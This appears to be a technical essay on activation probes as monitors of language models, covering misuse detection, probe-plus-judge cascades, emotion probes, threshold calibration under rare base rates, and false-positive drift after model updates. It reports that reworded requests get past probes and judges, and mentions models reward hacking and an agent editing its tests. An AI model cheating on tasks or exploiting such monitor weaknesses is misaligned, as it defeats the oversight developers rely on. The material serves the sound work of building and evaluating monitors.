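| Classifier | Everyday short, flagged | Everyday long, flagged | Short attacks, missed | Long attacks, missed | Multi-turn attacks, missed | Weighted error |
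|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
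| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The running average misses few multi-turn attacks, but only because it flags nearly all multi-turn security conversations, including 75.4% of the harmless ones. MultiMax catches almost every long attack but also flags 7.8% of long everyday requests. A version with 20 heads flags 82.1% of those requests, because each extra head adds another maximum that a stray token can raise.

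The rolling window is also the safer choice for emotion probes, because Hollowell's vectors often peaked on empty tokens. Ten tokens can hold a harmful phrase but may be too few for a discouraged tone, which may take several sentences to show.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. Computing an emotion vector as a difference of means avoids most of this cost, since the averages need only one pass through the data. But unlike training a probe, this method doesn't adjust the vector to reduce errors on long benign text.

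A probe can have a low weighted error and still fail seriously. The ordinary attention probe misses most long attacks, yet its weighted error is 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller LLM judge. One variant of the rolling design has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperforms every LLM judge they tried, but "comparable", which they use elsewhere, describes these results better. People who reword their requests to avoid detection still get past both probes and LLM judges.

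### A cheap probe in front of a language model

The rolling-window probe flags 0.7% of everyday short requests. Attacks are rare, so most of its flags on real traffic would probably be wrong. An LLM judge could check everything instead, but a judge as capable as the monitored model might double the cost of serving it. A cascade combines the two by setting two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ t₁, treat the request as benign
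- if t₁ < s < t₂, ask the LLM judge
- if s ≥ t₂, treat the request as an attack

The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM judge. A cascade that passed 8% of requests from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either model alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every request cost the same to judge, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures may describe different settings, or the requests passed on may be shorter than average. The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because the error bars overlap for most settings and the researchers traced the cost curve on the test data.

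A cascade of a probe and an LLM judge can be more accurate than the judge alone because the probe and the judge make different mistakes. The rolling-window probe misses half as many long attacks as Flash but twice as many multi-turn attacks. Past a certain point, passing more requests to the judge increased the cascade's error, because the judge's verdict replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable.

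OpenAI uses a longer chain that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Each later stage can take more time per case because fewer cases reach it.

A cascade would work well for monitoring emotion expressed in text, since the probe and the judge would be detecting the same thing. The judge is a weaker second stage for functional emotions, because it may dismiss a calm-sounding reply as readily as a passage of fiction. Bypassing the judge for the highest scores doesn't solve this, because many of those scores can come from role-play.

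Rerunning each session with and without the "desperate" component would be a better last stage, but at 200 continuations per session, testing 8% of 10,000 sessions would take 160,000 runs. The developer would need an intermediate stage before the reruns, such as an agent that checks each session for fiction, quotations and obvious practical reasons for the behaviour.

### Synthetic examples and scarce positives

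In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes interactions, those whose text suggests that significant harm might follow. The probes generalised well to varied real-world data and performed about as well as medium-sized LLM monitors while using around a millionth of the computation.

This is the most encouraging precedent for emotion probes because "high stakes", like emotion, is a matter of degree. But the researchers had removed examples with middling ratings, so the result shows only that a probe trained on synthetic data can separate clear cases in real text. The probe for lasting emotions showed no sign of separating even clear cases in natural documents.

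Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probes roughly matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model at detecting attempts to extract harmful information. Retraining the monitored model's final layer worked better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. They also found probes effective as the first stage of a multi-stage monitor, which the Gemini study later confirmed in another domain.

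Real examples of a rare state are hard to collect. If a state is as rare as answer thrashing was in Claude Mythos Preview's training, a random sample of 100,000 transcripts would contain about ten cases. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and honesty tasks with only a few positive examples. Training with many negatives worked better, on average, than training with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

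Deployment traffic can supply as many unemotional examples as a developer wants, but nobody has checked that each of them is unemotional. Suppose a developer has ten known positives and uses 10,000 random conversations as negatives. If the state really occurs in 1% of traffic, the "negatives" include about 100 unrecognised positives, ten times as many as the developer has labelled. This matters less than it might seem. If P is the average activation of positive cases and N that of true negatives, a difference of means gives

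P − (0.99N + 0.01P) = 0.99(P − N)

The direction is unchanged and the vector is only 1% shorter, assuming that the ten known cases resemble the 100 hidden ones. That assumption is doubtful if people found the ten because the model's outputs contained obvious complaints. The hidden positives would also distort any false-positive rate measured on the same conversations.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends another way to reduce the number of labels needed. In prompted probing, the researcher adds a description of the monitoring task to the text, then reads the activations. This suits monitoring for spam or misuse, where the added text can't change what the user asked for. It is riskier for emotion, because an added question can shift the probe's reading, as Martorell and Bianchi found.

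### Labels for each passage

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used a lot of labelled data to train a newer misuse probe on activations from Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe compresses each token's activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and feeds them into a small recurrent network. The network carries information from token to token, so the probe's score at each token can depend on what came earlier in the session.

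The labels apply to passages instead of whole conversations. An LLM divided each conversation into chunks containing one request, action or explanation. An LLM judge then answered a fixed set of branching questions based on the company's cyber policy, and followed both branches if an answer was uncertain. A chunk got a label only if every branch the judge followed led to the same verdict. Training used about a million labelled chunks.

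The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of benign validation sessions. At that threshold, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, an open model prompted to judge each chunk in a separate call. The probe's advantage was mostly in locating harm within a session, since the two methods detected similar shares of harmful sessions (94.1% and 92.6%).

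Much of this comes from labelling individual chunks of a session. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes on chunk labels and on one label per session, then measured how well they ranked chunks at false-positive rates below 10%. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on the model's assistance. The session-trained probe scored 0.641 and 0.614, although it was slightly better at ranking whole sessions. An emotion probe trained on conversation-level labels might likewise identify upsetting conversations but not the replies in which the emotion appears. That would be a problem if the aim is to catch an agent just before it edits its tests.

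Performance also differed between the synthetic test sessions and those from deployment. The table shows results for both, at thresholds set to flag at most 1% or 5% of benign validation sessions.

| Test sessions | Harmful, detected (1% setting) | Benign, flagged (1% setting) | Harmful, detected (5% setting) | Benign, flagged (5% setting) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.48% |
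| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% | 6.93% |

At the stricter setting, the probe misses about 8% of harmful synthetic sessions but 27% of harmful deployment sessions. Its training data included nearly 28,000 deployment conversations, so a probe trained only on synthetic text, such as an emotion vector built from stories, might do worse.

Even the deployment sessions are not a random sample of traffic, since about 45% of them contain harmful chunks. On 3,217 benign sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' coding sessions, the same probe flagged only 0.56% at the 5% setting. A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the probe and the kind of traffic, and a developer can't assume it will stay the same if either changes.

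Running the probe slows serving modestly. When the probe ran on an extra GPU, total output fell by 0.6% with 64 users at once. When it shared one of the model's own GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and applying all 171 emotion vectors to the same activation would take about 876,000, so the extra computation is unlikely to prevent a developer from monitoring emotions.

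Khatri distinguishes inline probes, which can stop a reply while the model is writing it, from asynchronous probes, which only observe. A developer who uses an inline probe also has to decide whether the reply continues if the probe is slow or crashes. Misuse monitoring may justify blocking the reply when the probe fails. Nobody yet knows how often an emotion probe's alarms are right, so an asynchronous probe that records scores is a more sensible start.

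### Written policies and checkable labels

Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled benign in sessions that also contained harm, compared with 0.80% in wholly benign sessions. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful, and the LLM judge that supplied the labels had apparently missed them. Labelling errors like these can also make a perfect emotion probe look faulty, but here a person could compare the text with the policy to see whether the probe or the judge was right.

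How easily someone can settle a dispute like this depends on the target.

| Target | What defines it | What could settle a disputed label |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | The company's written policy | Reading the text against the policy |
| Cheating on a task | The task's instructions | Comparing the agent's actions with the instructions |
| High stakes | A rating from 1 to 10 | More raters, who may still disagree |
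| Emotion expressed in text | Instructions to labellers | More raters, who may still disagree |
| Functional emotion | What caused the behaviour | An intervention on the model |

Probes for cheating are built much like emotion probes. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes a direction computed as a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. To find out what the direction represents, researchers at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, looked at the internet text that activated it most. They found passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and about an image-processing system that hid information to cheat. This links the direction to the concept of cheating, as a similar check by Sofroniew and colleagues does for emotions, but a model can represent cheating without doing it. Goodfire can compare the probe readings with what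 the agents did, and it reports that its probes catch cases that LLM monitors of the models' written reasoning miss. High precision is unusually easy to achieve in this setting because the models cheated in 50% to 96% of runs, so a probe that flagged every run would be right at least half the time.

Even with a written policy, some passages have no clear verdict. Alfano and colleagues excluded these passages from their error rates. If a fifth of passages were unclear, the published error rates would describe only the other four fifths, and every flag on an unclear passage would still take up a reviewer's time. The unclear share would probably be larger for emotion, because different theories of emotion can imply different labels for the same passage.

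A developer could also write a policy for emotion, such as having labellers mark any reply in which the Assistant, speaking as itself, expresses hopelessness about a task. Labellers could apply this policy fairly consistently, and most of the methods used for misuse probes would then carry over, including hard negatives, passage labels and cascades. A company can define cyber misuse by policy because it is entitled to decide what it won't allow. It can define expressed hopelessness just as legitimately, but that definition covers only what is expressed in the reply, and no rewording could extend it to functional emotions.

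Labels for functional emotions would therefore have to come from interventions, which limits how many a developer can produce. At 200 continuations per label, 10,000 labels would take two million continuations. In Alfano and colleagues' experiments, the recurrent probe did no better than a simpler one without memory when both had 10,000 labelled chunks, and did better only with more. A developer with a few hundred intervention labels has little reason to train anything more elaborate than a linear probe, and would do better to use most of those labels to measure the probe's errors.

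## Choosing a threshold when the target is rare

Even with good estimates of a probe's errors, a developer can't choose a threshold without some idea of how common the target state is. Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Among N conversations, the probe makes pN × TPR correct flags and (1 − p)N × FPR false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

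precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Epidemiologists apply the same formula to medical tests, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, and call the result the positive predictive value.

Nobody appears to have published true-positive and false-positive rates for an emotion probe on real traffic, so the table below assumes 80% and 1%. The base rates, 1.7% for negative affect and 0.01% for strong negative affect, come from LLM judges' ratings of Claude models. The two base rates describe different models and settings, and only illustrate a fairly rare state and a very rare one.

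| One million conversations | Base rate 1.7% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the target state | 17,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 13,600 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,830 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 58% | 0.8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the columns, because nearly all the traffic in both lacks the target. Reviewers would read about two flagged conversations for each real case they find at the higher base rate, and about 126 at the lower one.

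For the very rare state, catching all 100 real cases would raise precision only to 1.0%. To make half the alarms correct while still catching 80% of real cases, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.008%, or one conversation in 12,500. The same problem arises with LLM judges that look for banned content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the detections wrong.

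A higher threshold improves precision only if it removes a larger share of the false positives than of the true positives. Suppose it lowers the true-positive rate from 80% to 40% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. Precision for the very rare state rises from 0.8% to about 4%, but the probe now misses 60 of the 100 cases instead of 20.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after an alarm. If c is the burden of one review and b is the benefit of finding a real case, reviewing the flagged conversations is worthwhile when precision is above c/b. At a precision of 0.8%, finding a real case has to be worth at least 126 reviews. That may be reasonable for an automated check that takes little compute, but probably not for a person reading private conversations. If an LLM judge then keeps 90% of the correct alarms and discards 99% of the false ones, about 72 correct and 100 false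 alarms remain, for a precision of 42%. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, which is optimistic if emotional wording misleads both.

The base rate is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 showed negative affect in 2.6% of Claude.ai conversations according to its own system card, but in 3.1% according to the later card for Claude Opus 5, which included it for comparison. The difference could come from the traffic or the judge, but it only changes precision from 68% to 72% under the assumed error rates. A bigger worry is that the judges rate what the model expresses, which may not match its internal states. Anthropic says in its June card that it expects negative internal states to arise when tasks fail in deployment, but nobody knows how often they do.

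### How scoring every token multiplies alarms

The calculation so far allows one decision per conversation. A live monitor may score every token and raise an alarm as soon as one score reaches the threshold, so every token is another chance for a false alarm. If each of n tokens has an independent chance q of causing one, the chance of at least one in the conversation is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1%, the monitor flags 18% of harmless 200-token conversations and 86% of harmless 2,000-token conversations. To flag only 1% of the 2,000-token conversations, q would have to be about 0.0005%, or one token in 200,000.

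Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores aren't independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the scores are related. If each token has a probability q of triggering a false alarm, the probability of at least one in a conversation of n tokens is between q and nq, capped at 100%. For 2,000 tokens at 0.1% each, it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. If false alarms always came in blocks of 20 tokens, the conversation would have 100 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 2,000, and the rate would be 9.5%. A developer therefore can't calculate the false-positive rate for conversations from the rate for tokens, and has to measure it on whole conversations.

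More generally, Gao argues that error rates should be calculated per item that reviewers must check after an alarm. For an agent, that item may be a user's task, even if the agent attempts it ten times and the dataset has a row for each attempt. A 5% false-positive rate per attempt becomes about 40% per task if the attempts are independent. For an emotion monitor, the error rate should be per reply if reviewers check only the flagged reply, and per conversation if they have to read the whole conversation.

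One solution is to record the highest score in each harmless conversation and choose the threshold from those scores. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a system that monitors surgical video every second. A guarantee based on the highest score in the whole window covers the repeated checks, but it doesn't extend to longer windows. Similarly, a threshold chosen on chats of up to 2,000 tokens can't be relied on for an agent session of 50,000. The developer could use a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but would need to collect harmless examples for each one.

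Another option is to fix the number of tokens the probe reads. To measure whether Claude Mythos 5 recognised that it was being tested, Anthropic sampled 300 of the Assistant's tokens from each transcript and took the highest score on each of three probes. Longer transcripts then have no extra chances to produce a high score. But sampling can miss a short episode. In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, 300 random tokens have only about a 46% chance of including any part of a 20-token passage.

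### What a percentile threshold controls

Emotion research mostly uses percentiles to decide which readings are high. Hollowell colours a token only if its reading on a vector is above that vector's 90th percentile, a cut-off taken from Sofroniew and colleagues. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic highlights sparse autoencoder features for hidden emotions when they are above the 95th percentile, and its training checks use the 99th.

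These cut-offs work well for finding relatively high readings, but they can't show that a reading is high enough to indicate an emotion, because a tenth of readings are above the 90th percentile even in text with no emotional content, such as tax forms. In Hollowell's passages, the coloured text even includes contractions such as "didn't".

Setting the alarm threshold at a percentile fixes how many conversations the monitor flags, but not how many of those flags are correct. Flagging the top 1% of a million conversations always produces 10,000 flags. If 17,000 conversations have the target state, all of the flags could be correct, or none, and the monitor can catch at most 59% of the cases. If only 100 have it, precision can't exceed 1%, even if the probe ranks all 100 at the top.

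The developer also has to decide when to recalculate the percentile. If they do it every day, the monitor flags 1% of traffic every day, even if the state has disappeared or become ten times as common. If they calculate it once on a reference sample and keep that score as the threshold, the share of flagged traffic can change. A rise from 1% to 2% would then be worth investigating, although it could come from a change in what users talk about.

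A percentile threshold limits the false-positive rate. A monitor that flags 1% of all traffic can't wrongly flag more than 1% of all traffic, so its false-positive rate is at most 0.01/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 1.7%, the limit is 1.02%. The developer can know this without labels, but needs them to find out how many real cases the monitor catches.

### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

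A percentile estimated from a small sample can be badly wrong, because the sample may contain none of the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The strictest threshold the sample can support is its highest score, so that only scores above it raise an alarm.

Let c be the score that 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low if every case in the sample scores below c, since more than 5% of future harmless cases could then exceed it. One random case scores below c with probability 0.95, so m independent cases all do so with probability 0.95ᵐ, which must be no more than 0.05. This probability is 0.051 for 58 cases and 0.0485 for 59, so the developer needs at least 59 cases.

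In general, for a false-positive limit α and an accepted risk δ of being wrong,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless cases for 95% confidence | Harmless cases for 90% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 |
| 1% | 299 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 23,025 |

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) applies the same formula to factory inspection, where 150 normal items support a limit of 2% but give only 78% confidence in a limit of 1%.

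With more than the minimum number of harmless cases, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more real cases. In one of Gao's experiments, 69 harmless cases were barely enough to meet the 5% limit, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. In another, Gao had 372 harmless cases and could use the twelfth-highest score.

The cases have to be independent, so 200 replies from one session don't count as 200 cases. Gao's test data for a web-browsing agent had 2,237 rows, one for each point at which the agent was about to act, but only 28 separate kinds of harmless task. The calibration data had only 23 kinds, too few even for a 10% limit. Gao's method then sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm, and Gao rightly doesn't count the lack of false alarms as a success.

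For a functional emotion, labelling 299 harmless cases by intervention at 200 continuations each would take 59,800 continuations. The developer can use a random sample of unlabelled traffic instead. If the developer is 95% confident that the monitor flags at most 1% of all traffic, the false-positive rate can't be much higher. Any real cases in the sample can only raise the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more. This effect is small when the limit is far above the base rate. But when the limit is 0.008% and the base rate is 0.01%, the threshold may depend on real cases, and the developer needs labels again.

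Nothing similar helps to estimate the true-positive rate. If a developer has ten known cases and the probe catches eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

### When a valid threshold is still useless

Gao distinguishes whether the data can support a threshold from whether that threshold catches enough real cases. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose role-play makes up 10% of harmless conversations and always scores higher than real cases, while all other harmless conversations score lower than real cases. The AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold with a false-positive rate below 10% catches no real cases.

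Gao found milder versions of this in experiments on four targets: high-stakes requests from McKenzie and colleagues' data, refusals by a small Llama model, a Qwen agent's obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and the web-browsing agent's failures. Gao set thresholds that should keep false positives to 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them once to test data. The table shows results for the activation probes.

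| Target | AUROC | 5% limit: false positives | 5% limit: detected | 10% limit: false positives | 10% limit: detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Hidden instructions, final token | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Hidden instructions, mean | 0.922 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
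| Web-browsing failures | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The probe that averages over the request has a high AUROC (0.922) on hidden instructions but detects none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. A developer who saw only the AUROC would not have expected this failure. The two results differ partly because the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, while the detection rate covers groups of ten attempts at the same task.

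The final-token probe's threshold should have kept false positives below 10%, but the probe flagged 14 of the 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the two sets of tasks probably differ.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate in one kind of traffic. At the 5% setting, a comparison monitor that used only visible information wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, though that was only two flagged cases. An emotion probe could plausibly have the same problem on a larger scale. If it wrongly flagged 20% of role-play and nothing else, and role-play made up 5% of traffic, its overall rate would be only 1%.

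In a follow-up on refusals, Gao trained the probe specifically for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false positives. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, so the follow-up shows only that AUROC and detection at a given false-positive limit can move in opposite directions.

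Combining the activation probe with visible information raised detection of high-stakes requests at the 5% setting from 37.7% to 64.2%. No monitor met Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both limits, but Gao doesn't conclude that activation probes fail as alarms. Gao set the requirement in advance and doesn't present it as a universal standard. The experiment on hidden instructions had 38 positive cases, below its planned minimum of 40.

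### Estimating how common a state is

A developer may only want to know what share of traffic has the state, for instance to compare two kinds of task. This tolerates errors that would ruin an alarm, because nobody has to know which conversations the probe got wrong. As with the judges' ratings, the flagged share is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

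Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges, with error rates estimated from labelled examples. At a base rate of 1.7%, the probe in the first table flags 2.343% of conversations. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.79 gives 1.7%, even though 42% of the flags are wrong. Correcting the total doesn't make any individual flag more reliable, so a monitor that interrupts or steers the model would still act on 9,830 false flags per million conversations.

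The correction needs an accurate false-positive rate, especially when the state is very rare. The table shows the estimates if the developer assumes a rate of 1% but the real rate is slightly different.

| Real false-positive rate | Estimate when the base rate is 1.7% | Estimate when the base rate is 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.95% | 1.64% | below zero |
| 1.00% | 1.70% | 0.01% |
| 1.05% | 1.76% | 0.07% |

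An error of 0.05 percentage points matters little in the middle column, but in the last one it makes the state look seven times as common as it is, or gives an impossible negative estimate. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.05 points would take about 150,000 labelled harmless conversations. Researchers usually set a negative estimate to zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but that zero is not evidence that the state is absent.

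The estimate also becomes unstable when the probe flags real cases only slightly more often than harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem for LLM judges. With a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula divides by their difference, 0.04, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by 25. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, because the flagged share no longer depends on the base rate.

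Error rates measured for one unit can't be used to correct a share measured in another, so an emotion probe's error rates for single replies can't correct a share of conversations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) has this problem with an LLM judge that monitors customer transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of known defect patterns, but the correction requires the share of defective turns it catches, so the paper treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover any defects it missed there.

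The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in the labelled examples and in the traffic. If role-play grows from 5% to 6% of traffic, the false-positive rate of the probe that wrongly flags 20% of role-play rises from 1% to 1.2%. The estimated base rate then rises by about 0.25 percentage points, even though the state has not become more common. That increase is 25 times the entire base rate of the very rare state.

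Comparing two groups is easier if the probe has the same error rates in both. The false-positive rate then cancels in the subtraction, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows for comparisons between sets of chemical compounds:

difference in flagged shares = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

With the assumed rates, a real difference of 0.30 points, between 2.0% and 1.7%, appears as 0.24 points. If the probe has the same error rates in both groups, the developer can tell which group has more of the state without knowing those rates, as long as the probe flags real cases more often than harmless ones. But equal error rates are a strong assumption for groups such as coding sessions and role-play. To check it, the developer would have to label a sample from each group, and at a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one real case.

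## Whether a threshold survives new traffic and new model versions

Even carefully measured error rates go out of date as users bring new kinds of requests and developers replace models. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts can flag 15% after an update, even though the probe's AUROC hardly changes. Researchers have measured such failures for probes that detect jailbreaks and harmful requests, but apparently not yet for emotion probes.

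### From curated prompts to real users

Calibration transfer means that a threshold keeps its intended false-positive rate on harmless traffic from a different source. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested it on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Four of the detectors read the model's internals: a linear probe; MTK, which compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts layer by layer; GradSafe, which compares gradients; and HiddenDetect, which checks the activations for signs of refusal. A fifth measures only how improbable the prompt's wording is.

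For each detector and model, the researchers chose the threshold that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. On WildChat, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher than that. The table shows the linear probe's results.

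| Model | ToxicChat, flagged | WildChat, flagged | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The first two columns use the Dolly threshold. The last column uses a new threshold set on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The new threshold brought false positives back to roughly 5% or less, but it lowered average detection over twelve kinds of jailbreak by 20 to 36 percentage points. The Dolly threshold was too low, so it detected more attacks but also flagged far too many harmless prompts.

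The researchers had also used Dolly prompts as harmless examples when they built the linear probe and MTK, which helps explain why those prompts scored so low. An emotion probe could have the same problem. The usual method removes from each emotion vector the directions that vary most in a set of neutral transcripts. Readings on those transcripts probably vary less than readings on other unemotional text, so a threshold set at the 99th percentile of the transcript readings would be too low for real traffic.

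Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but the transfer was still inexact. A developer should therefore calibrate more than once on their own product's traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied a monitor that reads users' queries instead of activations and looks for groups of accounts trying to copy a model. Thresholds set once on early weeks of WildChat raised false alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks, against a target of 1%. Recalculating the threshold from the previous eight weeks kept the false alarm rate close to the target for only one of the monitor's tests.

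### The same ranking with a different false-positive rate

Replacing the model can change the scores even if the traffic stays the same. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless cases and 3 for real ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless cases. The table shows what happens if an update shifts every score by the same amount and the developer keeps the old threshold.

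| | Harmless cases flagged | Real cases detected | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores does.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both kinds of failure in real models. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later version of the model. They tested 16 pairs of open models and repeated the test for two of those pairs on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total.

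The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its first chat version, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection of harmful prompts nearly doubled, from 40% to 79%, because the probe was flagging more prompts of all kinds. With the next chat version, much as in the last row of the invented example, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value and detection fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

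A rise in the false positive rate to 15% would make most alarms for rare states useless. At a base rate of 1.7%, no more than about 10% of flagged cases would be real, even if the probe caught every real case.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which went from a base model to its chat version. In the other nine, which covered new chat releases and individual stages of post-training, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so these results don't show that updates between chat models are safer.

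The token position where a probe is read also matters. When Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt's tokens, as they normally did, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 more than doubled the false-positive rate of the chat model's probe. When they read only the last token of the formatted prompt, the same update at least halved the rate. They had also chosen the layer again, so the position may not explain the whole difference. Emotion researchers often read the last token before the reply, and a new chat format can change that token or the text before it.

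### Checks and repairs after an update

In an earlier study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four targets, including high-stakes situations and personal information, then compressed or fine-tuned two open models and measured the change in AUROC. Compression lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still present, but in a direction the old probe no longer matched.

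By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes in the later study needed attention. Shire and Kim also compared several checks across 156 combinations of model pair and layer. A rule based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many scored above the old threshold caught 93.6% of them, and correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught slightly more, but raised false alarms in almost half of the other cases. Duan's results suggest that probes still rank prompts well after a model is compressed, but a developer who compresses a model should still count how many prompts score above the old threshold.

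Counting works well because the failure comes mostly from changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores. Those two numbers explained the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 comparisons Shire and Kim had set aside for this test, while the average alone did so in 73.0%. Spread matters because few harmless scores are near the threshold. In the invented example, raising their standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 with the same average would increase false positives from 1% to 6%.

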